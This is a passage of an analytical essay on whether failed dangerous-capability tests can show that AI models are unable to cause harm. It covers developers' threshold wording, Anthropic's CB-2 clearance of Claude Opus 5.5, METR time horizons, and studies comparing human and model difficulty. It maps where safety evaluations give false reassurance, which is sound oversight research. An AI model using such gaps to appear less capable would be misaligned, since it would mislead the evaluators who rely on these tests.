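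The need for many skills offers less protection when a model has human help. A model acting alone needs every skill the harm requires, but one working for a competent attacker needs only the skills the attacker lacks, so strength in a single area may be enough. The containment argument has the same problem, and the paper's remark about specialists that depend on human help doesn't resolve it.

Even for a model that acts alone, a low floor rules out a harm only if the harm requires the weak skills. A complex attack takes several abilities but not every ability, so a model that is poor at visual puzzles can still hack almost as well if it works entirely through text commands. An average over many skills can also mislead in the other direction, because a respectable average can hide the one missing skill that would stop the model. The safest form of the argument therefore names a few skills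 that the harm requires, which makes it an argument from containment again.

### How developers word the link

The company frameworks define their thresholds by what a model would let people do, while tests measure how well the model answers questions or completes exercises. A claim has to connect the two, and its wording varies a good deal.

| Developer and year | Field | What the developer says about its tests | Does it claim that the test is easier than the harm? |
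|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Hacking | "effective rule-out evaluations" | Yes, with reasons |
| OpenAI, 2026 (GPT-5.5 Instant) | Hacking | Excelling at three benchmarks is necessary for a High rating, but not sufficient | Yes, with reasons drawn from past attacks |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Biology and chemistry | The model does not get people through "key bottleneck stages" | It implies this |
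| OpenAI, 2025 | Biology | Several tests "indicate" that models are "on the cusp" of helping novices | No, the tests are indicators |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Tests are "relevant to" a threshold | No |

The explicit claims that a test is easier than the real task are about hacking, where the exercises resemble real attacks and a computer can score them. In biology the claims are less explicit. OpenAI's safety documentation for its model GPT-Rosalind 5.5 describes each test with a question, such as whether models can find and fix errors in expert-written laboratory protocols. This makes clear what the test measures, but not how its difficulty compares with that of any threat.

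A claim that the proxy is easier than the harmful step is also of little use without a pass mark. OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were not dangerous at hacking because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level exercises. Stein-Perlman pointed out that one of its systems, Deep Research, had scored 70% on those exercises, and that OpenAI had not said what score would have worried it. The biology results for OpenAI's o3 were stronger still, since it matched or beat human experts on three of four tests. OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below its threshold without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion.

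Anthropic has moved away from strict rules of this kind. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of its safety policy adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic also now admits more doubt, writing in September 2026 about its threshold for known weapons that "it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes".

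### How Anthropic cleared Claude Opus 5.5

On 22 September 2026 Anthropic published its judgement that Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can, in Anthropic's words, "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of such weapons. A well-resourced team with the model could then do, from start to finish, what would otherwise require recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached a lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns known weapons and people with basic technical training.

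The CB-2 wording is recent. An earlier version described help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents. Anthropic called the change a clarification, though the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) lists it as an "updated threshold". On its face, replacing a world-leading specialist is harder than assisting a team that already has experts. A harder threshold makes it more plausible that any given test is easier than the threat, but it also lets a model pass many tests without reaching the threshold.

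Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 had results close to those of Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. So most of the evidence is in the Mythos 5.1 system card, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier. The table gives the main results from that card.

| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (known weapons) | 0.81 and 0.87 | Notable above 0.80: passed |
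| Virology questions with images (known weapons) | 0.58 | Expert average 0.221: passed |
| Designing DNA that gets past screening (known weapons) | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | Even "low concern" requires 10 of 10: failed |
| Biology experts' rating of the help they got | Median 2 out of 4 | 4 means comparable to a world-leading expert |
| Chemistry experts' rating | Two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, one gave it 0 | As above |
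| Planning exercise against a crop disease, generalist biologists against plant specialists | Specialists slightly ahead, but the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure | Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart |

The company's list of tests for novel weapons also includes two on predicting and designing biological sequences, one of which compares models with 57 people who work in machine learning and biology.

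The one clear failure in the table, on DNA screening, belongs to the other threshold and doesn't count towards the CB-2 judgement. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it is "increasingly concerned" that the results are not meaningful proxies for whether the designs would work. It gives four weaknesses in the model as its reasons for the CB-2 conclusion: weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration, and mistakes that take significant expertise to catch. These come largely from what experts and other testers noticed when they worked through scenarios with the model, and none is a test score.

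No simple, safe task stands in for the harm here the way a hacking exercise does, but there is still an implied order of difficulty. The proxy is impressing expert reviewers, and the real step is replacing a world-leading specialist. The reasoning is that if a model could replace such a specialist, reviewers who worked with it would recognise that level of expertise. No expert has yet scored a model that high.

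This order is plausible, but it might not hold for every model. A model's useful contribution might not look like expertise. For example, it could produce a design that works but explain it poorly. A well-resourced team might also bring its own ideas and strategy, which would make two of the four weaknesses matter less. The last of the four is the best reply to this. Anthropic's testers found scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, while others carried them forward. A team without the relevant specialist is therefore badly placed to notice them. Laboratory work would expose some of the mistakes, but it would take time and money.

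Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The chemistry ratings come from three people, one of whom disagreed sharply with the other two. Testers mostly used an earlier version of the model that Anthropic had trained without its usual safeguards, and Anthropic says the calibration problems may be more pronounced in that version. The crop-disease exercise suggests greater capability, since generalists with the model came close to specialists, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without it. This does not show that the model can replace a world-leading specialist, but one would expect such a result from a model approaching that level. Anthropic holds the Mythos 5.1 judgement "with some uncertainty".

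Outside testers added little on this question. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists two evaluators that tested the model before release: Frontier Design, which ran the crop-disease exercise for Mythos 5.1, and METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities. But METR (2026) looked at AI research and development, with five tasks and ten business days of access, and wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". Anthropic did not rely only on the judgement about CB-2. It released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as its earlier top models, so the model would still have some protection if that judgement were wrong.

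### When models pass the easier tests

Once a model passes a test, that test can no longer support an inability argument. This had happened for known weapons by 2025. Anthropic explains that when it released Claude Opus 4, better test results meant that it "could no longer confidently rule out" real help to people with basic scientific training, so it added safeguards as a precaution. That left inability arguments for the harder threshold, where the easy tests provide little evidence because models already pass them.

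Developers can still compare a new model with one they have already cleared, as Anthropic often does. Anthropic ruled out its AI research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because the model was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated test. *Claude Opus 5*, by Zvi, describes similar reasoning for that model: it was roughly as capable as Mythos, which had not passed, so it did not pass either. Zvi thinks this makes sense, provided that Opus 5's lower price and higher speed don't change the answer.

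The comparison relies on an ordering of models instead of an ordering of tasks, and that ordering can also be wrong. Opus 5 was about as good as Anthropic's top public model on many practical tasks, but in Zvi's account it was weaker at chaining software exploits together, partly because Anthropic had avoided training it on hacking. Models that perform similarly on ordinary tests can therefore differ on a dangerous skill, and the next model might be stronger at it instead. Small differences can also add up over several comparisons. Anthropic found modest gains from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1, and a modest difference between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A chain of such comparisons is no more reliable than the original judgement on Mythos 5, and Anthropic had said in June that without safeguards that model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

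For AI research, developers have a better option than a proxy, because they can directly measure the outcome they worry about. Anthropic cites measures of its own pace of development, which do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling. Nobody can collect the same evidence about weapons. The alternative there is expert judgement, which is slow and relies on people's sense of what is hard. Zvi complains that Anthropic's autonomy tests are "fully saturated", meaning that models score too close to the top for the results to be informative, and that the company is "going on vibes".

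Developers can also write harder tests. Strong models could then fail again, but a failure would be weaker evidence that the model can't do the harmful step. A proxy hard enough to stop a strong model has to be close to the real step in difficulty, so a much smaller quirk of the format than in the Rasch example is enough to make the proxy harder than the real step.

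## How well does human difficulty predict what models can do?

When designers choose a proxy because it would be easier for people than the harmful step, they assume it will be easier for the model too. Nobody can check this on harmful steps, but several groups of researchers have compared how hard the same harmless tasks are for people and for models. When two tasks are far apart in difficulty, the one that is harder for people is nearly always harder for models. This is much less reliable when the tasks are close in difficulty, which is the case that matters for strong models.

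### Human working time as a yardstick

The best evidence of agreement comes from METR, which measures software tasks by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The paper's roughly 170 tasks take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to say which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

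To measure human times, METR recruited professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and timed more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, which suits times that differ by multiples. METR had no timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated how long they would take.

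Failed attempts do not affect the human time, and the professionals failed 272 of their 558 attempts at the longer tasks. A task that most experts fail but the others finish in an hour therefore counts as a one-hour task, just like one that every expert finishes in an hour. Success rate is also a measure of human difficulty, and it would rate the first task as harder.

Each model attempted each task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues compared the models' average success rate on each task with the logarithm of its human time. Human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in success rate between tasks (an R² of about 0.8). Models also tended to succeed at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between pairs of models.

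Much of that 80% comes from the very wide range of the tasks. Almost any solver will find it easier to recognise a script file than to do a day's engineering, and an evaluator seldom needs to compare two tasks so far apart. A rough calculation converts the 80% into the chance that the harder of two tasks for humans is the easier one for models. It assumes that task lengths are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one second to 30 hours, and that the scatter around the trend follows a bell curve of the same width everywhere.

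| How much longer the second task takes people | Chance that models do worse on the first task |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 38% |
| 10 times | 17% |
| 100 times | 3% |

On these figures, a proxy that takes people one hour would be harder for models than a ten-hour real step about one time in six. This estimate describes the average of many models, and the rate would be higher for any single model because each has its own quirks. Errors in the human times make the estimate too high, because some apparent reversals are only tasks that were timed badly.

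The trend is also uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) re-analysed METR's later data, covering 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated each task's difficulty from the AI models' results and allowed the trend to curve. It was close to linear over most of the range, but difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Their statistical models also predicted held-out results better than METR's approach.

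They conclude that a jump in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The flat stretch also matters for proxy tasks. An evaluator might use a five-minute exercise to stand for a 25-minute step and consider the fivefold margin safe, but the two tasks may be almost equally hard for models. Which one is harder for a model would then depend mostly on the peculiarities of each task.

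Nguyen and Fithian also had to account for a correlation between one AI's repeated attempts at the same task, which succeed or fail together more often than its general ability and the task's difficulty would explain. A model can be unusually good or bad at a particular task, and an inability argument based on one model and one proxy task can be wrong for this reason.

### How precise are the human times?

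Even the ranking of tasks by human difficulty can be uncertain. In a March post, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, while 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. On METR's figures, the average of four attempts falls within a factor of about 1.65 of the true length 80% of the time.

Evaluators cannot time anyone doing the real step, so they have to estimate how long it would take. Suppose they estimate both tasks and conclude that the real step would take ten times as long as the proxy. With errors of the size METR found, and no other information, the proxy would take people longer than the real step in about 6% of such cases. If the estimates differ by only a factor of two, that rises to about a third. These figures don't account for any differences between people and models.

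The problem is worst for long tasks. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had human timings for only five of those 31, so the difficulty ratings in this range, where the strongest models now fall, rest mostly on expert opinion.

### Strong models that fail short tasks

A model's success rate falls gradually as tasks get longer, so its time horizon isn't a sharp limit on what it can do. Kwa and colleagues found that tasks a model completes 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those it completes half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, yet it completed several tasks that take people more than four hours. If the same ratio held for o3, it would also have failed a fifth of its attempts at tasks that take people roughly 18 to 28 minutes.

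METR's March post gives a more recent example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. METR noticed that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them. To see how much this mattered, it refitted its curve as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its estimated 50% horizon fell to 9 hours, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

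This happens because METR's curve can fit the failures on short tasks only by sloping gently, so it crosses 50% at longer tasks and 80% at shorter tasks than it would without those failures. On the original fit, Opus 4.6 failed one in five attempts at tasks that take people a little over an hour and completed half its attempts at tasks that take them 12 hours.

Single tasks can also change a model's score a lot. Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one eight-hour task on training a small language model, while its successor, Opus 4.6, succeeded every time. When METR removed the tasks it had made public, about 15% of the suite, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to a little over seven hours. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of eight-hour optimisation tasks that Opus 4.6 is unusually good at. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. METR considers the choice of tasks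 the largest source of uncertainty in its results.

### Tasks unlike METR's

Harmful steps may not resemble METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and an automatic scorer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the solver works. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length predicted, and had particular trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to search for information. This is evidence that test tasks are easier than harmful steps, because a real intrusion or laboratory project is messier than almost any test of it. A harmful step that takes humans as long as the test task would then be harder for models, as test designers hope.

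Human difficulty also depends on which people are timed. In another check, Kwa and colleagues used real coding jobs from METR's own projects. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. An evaluator's choice of whom to time could therefore change a proxy task's measured difficulty by a factor of ten.

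METR claims much less for other fields. Its researchers report that time horizons can differ by a large factor between domains, and their checks on more realistic software tasks did not rule out slower progress on the work needed to automate engineers' jobs. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) argues more generally that human time cannot fully explain AI performance, since AI still struggles with some simple spatial reasoning and quickly does some work that would take people extremely long. *BRIDGE* (2026) builds a difficulty scale from models' results and only afterwards matches it to human times. This is a sensible way to learn what is hard for a model, but it still requires results on the task in question.

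### Exam questions and short answers

Outside software, the agreement is weaker and varies from one kind of task to the next. In an early study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues tested successive language models on questions whose difficulty for people they could measure, such as additions and anagrams. The models did better on questions that people find easier, but they made some mistakes even on the easiest ones. Those models are long out of date, but METR's results for Opus 4.6 suggest that the pattern has persisted.

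Test designers also compare difficulty for people and models, because they would like to try out exam questions on language models instead of pupils. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the attempts. GPT-3.5 reproduced the order of difficulty of one set of questions well (rank correlation 0.87, where 1 means the same order), but results for other subjects and tests vary widely. A 2024 study by He-Yueya and colleagues found significant misalignment between models and people, and that smaller models were sometimes closer to people than larger ones.

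Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested eight model set-ups on 15 fraction problems that 536 middle-school students had answered. They asked the models to predict a typical student's answers, and then to answer as individual students with particular skills and gaps. When Gemini 3.0 Flash predicted a typical student's answers, its order of difficulty had a rank correlation of only 0.24 with the real students' order. When it answered as individual students, the correlation was 0.86 to 0.90.

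The correlation of 0.24 may be low largely because it comes from a model that finds all the problems easy. If a model answers nearly everything correctly, its few mistakes give little information about which questions are harder, and a rank correlation based on them is mostly noise. Such a model would not fail an easy proxy, so a low correlation can occur even when the results are very reassuring. This matters when estimating a violation rate from these studies.

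In *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, Hardy (2026) studied how well models mark short answers written by schoolchildren, a task at which they are far from perfect. He pooled 890 results from published studies, all on the same ten questions. He measured how closely a model's marks agreed with human marks, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. For each question he also had the agreement between two human markers, which measures how hard people find it to mark.

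In Hardy's most careful analysis, the estimated effect of agreement among human markers on models' agreement with them was 0.00, with a plausible range from −0.27 to 0.28. The effect would be positive if models and people found the same questions hard to mark. Some of the questions that human markers found easiest were the hardest for models. Models also agreed less with people on reading questions than on science questions, however consistent the human markers were.

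Ten questions are too few to rule out a modest relationship in either direction. Markers may also disagree because the marking guide is vague, not because the task is hard. Still, agreement between experts did not detectably predict how models would do here, though it is tempting to treat it as a sign that a proxy is easy and well defined.

### Words that people find and models miss

In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, solvers make as many words as they can from seven letters, and every word must include one particular letter. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, ran 39 configurations of language models on 58 of these puzzles. They had results from 10,000 human solvers per puzzle, so they knew quite precisely what share of people found each word. The rank correlation between the words people missed and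 the words models missed ranged from 0.28 for some of the Qwen models to 0.42 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Some of the mismatches are extreme. When "data" was available, about 9% of people missed it, while the models missed it 94% of the time. For "loll", the miss rates were 17% for people and 98% for models. Weak models don't fully explain these gaps. Of the 39 configurations, 30 belong to the Qwen3 family, and the best of those found only about a quarter of the valid words. Even if all 30 missed "data" every time, the other nine, of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, must have missed it at least 73% of the time for the total to reach 94%. For "loll", they must have missed it at least 93% of the time.

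Solvers in this puzzle have to think of the words themselves, so a model that misses "data" may still recognise it as a word. None of the models' final lists contained a word with a forbidden letter, so they could check words against the rules. People could also use hints, such as a grid of the remaining words by first letter and length. The difficulty comes from this form of the task, and asking models to check a list of words would rank the words quite differently by difficulty.

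### Sentences that trip up readers

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) tested people and 31 models on seven kinds of sentences that psychologists have found people misread. Each person or model read a sentence and answered a question about it. Four of the kinds are garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first interpretation. For example, one question asks whether the man hunted the deer in "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which the sentence does not say. The other three kinds strain memory or logic, for instance by putting one clause inside another inside a third.

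People found all seven kinds of sentence hard, with an average accuracy of 28.3%. They did about as badly on garden-path sentences (25.8%) as on the rest (32.4%). GPT-5, with its reasoning effort set to low, scored 46.8% on the garden-path sentences and 93.7% on the rest. Of the seven kinds, people did best on a type of garden-path sentence (41.7%), but GPT-5 did worse on that type than on any of the three kinds that rely on memory or logic.

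When the seven kinds are ranked by average accuracy, the correlation between the human and model rankings tends to rise with model size, and it is 0.93 for OpenAI's o4-mini. The same study therefore contains both a near-perfect correlation and large inversions, depending on the model. It is also easy to read too much into a correlation based on only seven kinds, and it doesn't show whether people and models find the same individual sentences difficult.

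Two features of the experiment make the comparison less direct. First, people saw the sentences one word at a time, at half a second per word, and had five seconds to answer, while models get the whole text at once, so some of the human difficulty comes from these conditions. Second, much of GPT-5's difficulty disappeared when it reasoned more. Its accuracy on the type people found easiest rose by 29 points, to 94%, and its average across all seven types reached 88.9%. An evaluator who tested only the low reasoning setting would have recorded inversions that the same model does not show when it reasons more.

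### Dutch word puzzles

A newer study allows a comparison with one of the strongest recent models. In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote puzzles in which three clues point to a single Dutch word. One puzzle's clues describe a football coach, a drink similar to eggnog and a profession. The answer is "advocaat", which is the coach's surname, the drink and the Dutch word for lawyer. Three native speakers attempted each of the 200 test puzzles, and people were right 54% of the time.

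Models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Using its maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model from July 2026, solved 95.3% of the 57 puzzles that all three people solved, but also 72.5% of the 43 that all three missed. Van Noord and Voors read those 43 puzzles and could not find a single cause for the model's success. They concluded that it seems better at coming up with candidate words and judging them.

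Some of the 43 puzzles are probably not very hard, since each had only three attempts. If all 200 puzzles had been equally difficult, with a 54% chance of success on each attempt, about 19 would still have ended up with no correct answer by chance. The groups therefore separate easy from hard puzzles only roughly, and part of Sol's success on the "impossible" ones may be because some of them were easier than that label suggests.

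The study also shows one reason for the agreement. Answer words that were common or had more Wikipedia entries were easier for both people and models. Both learn more about things that come up often, so we should expect some overlap in what they find difficult.

### A single number for unevenness

Morris and colleagues propose an index of jaggedness, which reduces the comparison between a model's profile and the human one to a single number. For each task, one takes the model's score, subtracts the human average and divides by the human standard deviation, a measure of how much people vary. The result, a z-score, says how many standard deviations the model is above or below the average person. To stop a few extreme scores from dominating, they cut off values beyond a limit such as 3 in either direction. The index is the standard deviation of the z-scores across tasks:

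J = √( (1/N) × Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

Here N is the number of tasks, zᵢ the z-score on task i, and z̄ the average z-score. A model gets 0 if it beats people, or trails them, by the same margin on every task.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks, the AIME mathematics competition and the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on AIME, against a human average of 6.24 with a standard deviation of 3.5, which gives a z-score of 1.99. It scored 41% on the puzzles, against a human average of 64.2%, which gives a z-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the z-scores, or 1.50 in this case. Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, had z-scores of 2.29 and 0.47, and an index of 0.91.

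| | Mathematics z-score | Visual puzzles z-score | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

They offer this as an illustration, and the numbers have limitations. The top AIME score of 15 gives a z-score of 2.50, and a perfect score on the visual puzzles gives 1.57, so a model that answered every question in both tests correctly would have an index of about 0.47. Part of the fall from 1.50 to 0.91 therefore reflects a model having little room left to improve in mathematics while it caught up on puzzles. The two human averages also come from different groups, since AIME attracts strong mathematics students.

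The index is useful for seeing whether models are becoming more like people overall, but less useful for judging a proxy. It averages over all the tasks in a profile, so a model with a low index may still have one deep weakness. The cut-off also hides the extreme strengths that worry evaluators, since a model ten standard deviations above experts at a dangerous skill would count as only three above.

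### A human-easy test that models learned in six months

ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the visual puzzles, is a more extreme example. It is a set of interactive environments whose rules the solver has to work out by acting in them. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), the non-profit that runs the test, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that humans solve all of the environments. When the test launched in March 2026, no leading AI model scored as high as 1%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score in the foundation's first figures, at 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest in its April revision, at 0.50%.

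METR estimated that the same model, Opus 4.6, had a 50% time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. Anyone who had used ARC-AGI-3 as an easy proxy for demanding engineering work would have wrongly concluded that Opus 4.6 could not do such work. These results clearly show the danger of relying on human difficulty, although no sensible evaluator would pick a proxy so different from the real step.

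The gap then closed quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and it treats this score as comparable with the earlier ones. The same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of what has happened.

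A mismatch between human and model difficulty may last only a few months, so a study of last year's models may be a poor guide to current ones. How hard a test is for a model also depends on the software around the model. A change of software accounted for the entire difference between 62.7% and 99.9%, and measuring how hard the puzzles are for people would not have predicted it.

### From correlation to violation rate

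The Dutch puzzles make it possible to calculate a violation rate, which none of these correlations provides. Suppose a model attempts one puzzle picked at random from the 57 that all three people solved and another from the 43 that nobody solved. Because the picks are independent, solving the hard puzzle doesn't change the model's chance of solving the easy one, so its violation rate for such pairs equals its error rate on the easy puzzles.

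| Model | Solved of the 43 that no one solved | Solved of the 57 that everyone solved | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 21% | 56% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 47% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 73% | 95% | 5% |
| All 27 model settings together | 17% | 41% | 34% |

The figure in the last row is lower than the 59% average error rate on the easy puzzles because it counts only cases in which a model solved the hard puzzle, and most of those cases come from the stronger models.

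Human difficulty predicts GPT-4.1's results more strongly than Sol's. GPT-4.1 drops 48 points between the easy and the hard group, while Sol with maximum reasoning drops 23. Yet GPT-4.1 fails the easy puzzles more than four times as often as Sol. As models improve, the violation rate and the strength of the link between human and model difficulty can therefore move in opposite directions.

The result also depends heavily on the reference class. In the earlier Bayes calculation, which started from a 20% chance that the model can do the real step, a failure would lower that chance to about 1% using Sol's violation rate and about 11% using Gemma's. A developer who does not know how strong the new model is cannot tell which rate to use. Across all 27 settings together, a model fails an easy puzzle 34% of the time when it can do a random hard one and 65% of the time when it cannot. Failing the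 easy puzzle is then only weak evidence that a model can't do the hard one, because an incapable model is only about twice as likely to fail as a capable one.

These pairs are random, but designers do not choose proxies at random. A proxy that resembles the real step should draw on the same skills, so success on one would make success on the other more likely and lower the violation rate. But failures also cluster in certain kinds of task. At its low reasoning setting, GPT-5 made errors on 35% to 68% of the garden-path sentences, depending on the type, and on at most 2% of the sentences in two of the other three kinds. If a proxy is a kind of task that the model is bad at, the average violation rate over all tasks will be far too low for that proxy. Correlations across a whole test do not show which kinds of task those are.

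A developer normally relies on a suite of tasks, which predicts performance on harder tasks much better than a single task does. In the Dutch study, no model setting that scored below 70% on the easy puzzles solved more than 21% of the hard ones, and every setting above 70% solved at least 31%. The total score on the easy puzzles was therefore a good guide to performance on the hard ones, even though the result on any one easy puzzle was not. How reassuring a 21% ceiling is depends on the harm. Gemma 3 27B failed 44% of the puzzles that all three people solved, but still solved about one in five of those that none of them solved. If the real step were like those hard puzzles, and an attacker could try several different versions of it and recognise a success, ten tries would succeed at least once about 90% of the time.

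## Why do models find different things hard?

Models and people differ in what they find hard mostly on certain kinds of task, so an evaluator who understood why could spot some misleading proxies in advance. Researchers and commentators have proposed five main causes: models learn mostly from text; developers train them hardest on tasks that a computer can grade; models take in words and pictures differently from people; small errors build up over long jobs; and models can make many attempts and recall far more than any person.

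Any of these can distort a test in two ways. If it makes the proxy harder for the model than the real step, a failure gives false reassurance, because the model may still be able to do the harm. If it makes the proxy easier, a failure is still good evidence that the model can't do the harm, but there will be false alarms, because models will pass the proxy before they can do the harm.

### Moravec's paradox

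The best-known claim about this mismatch comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that matching a one-year-old at seeing and moving around was hard and perhaps impossible. He explained this by evolution. Animals have had about a billion years to get good at seeing and moving, so people do both without effort and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and Moravec thought it seems hard only because we have not yet mastered it.

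If Moravec's paradox were a general law, tasks that are easy for people would be hard for machines, so a proxy task that people find easier than the harmful step would be harder for a model. But *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, says nobody has tested it. Narayanan imagines plotting every task by its difficulty for people and for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering lost scripts. AI researchers find these dull or hopeless, so they talk about the tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, like playing soccer or searching the web. Anyone who looks only at those tasks will see a strong negative relationship, whatever the full plot would show. METR's measurements support him, since the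 software tasks that take people longer are usually harder for models too.

However, developers can bring the problem back by how they choose proxies. An inability argument needs proxies that the model fails and that look no harder than the real step. This leaves tasks that look easy to people but that the model fails, much the same group that Moravec described. His paradox can therefore be false about tasks in general and still fairly describe the proxies in a safety argument.

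Narayanan also thinks the paradox gives false comfort about whatever AI is currently bad at. Computer vision was a standard example of a hard problem until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Researchers had worked out most of the ideas behind deep learning before Moravec's book came out, but they had not yet run them on graphics chips. A safety argument that relied on machines being unable to recognise objects would have failed around 2012 or 2013, with little warning.

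### Lacking an ability or failing to show it

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or capacity a creature has, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies the distinction to AI. Babies, for example, seem to know about gravity, because in puppet shows they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their favourite toys, apparently because they have poor control of their hands.

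Researchers can also use the distinction to confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Firestone considers this much better evidence of inability, because Nim's vocal tract could not explain his failure.

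Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, which avoids any debate about whether a machine "knows" things. They call any cause of failure other than a lack of competence an auxiliary factor. They complain that AI researchers are careful not to infer an ability from a success, but readily infer a lack of ability from a failure. The same asymmetry underlies the idea that a failed safety test is more informative than a passed one.

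They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor in language models:

- The test may demand something besides the ability of interest, such as answering in an unusual format.
- The model may not get enough computation. In one experiment, a model had to say what was too big in a sentence about making lamps from glow sticks and jars. It preferred the wrong answer after a few rounds of internal processing and the right one after more.
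- One process inside the model may interfere with another. Researchers found that a small network had learned a general method for a type of addition but still did badly on new sums, because memorised answers got in the way until later training removed them.

Good elicitation should fix the shortage of computation, but it may not remove an awkward demand in the test, because that demand is part of the task the evaluators chose.

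An inability argument depends on whether the obstacle that stops the model in the test is also present in the real step. Suppose a model fails a hacking exercise because it cannot count reliably. A psychologist studying its reasoning would discount that failure, but an evaluator should do so only if the real attack requires no counting or the attacker can give the model a tool that counts. A weakness unrelated to hacking skill can still prevent an attack if it is present on every attempt.

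Excusing every failure in this way would also be a mistake. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses whether researchers are consistent when they overlook people's slips but hold models to near-perfect accuracy. Applying the same standard to both would remove some apparent weaknesses in models, but it wouldn't show that any particular failure is superficial. To find that out, researchers need to remove the suspected obstacle and test again, as with Nim.

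### Skills learned from text and skills learned by hand

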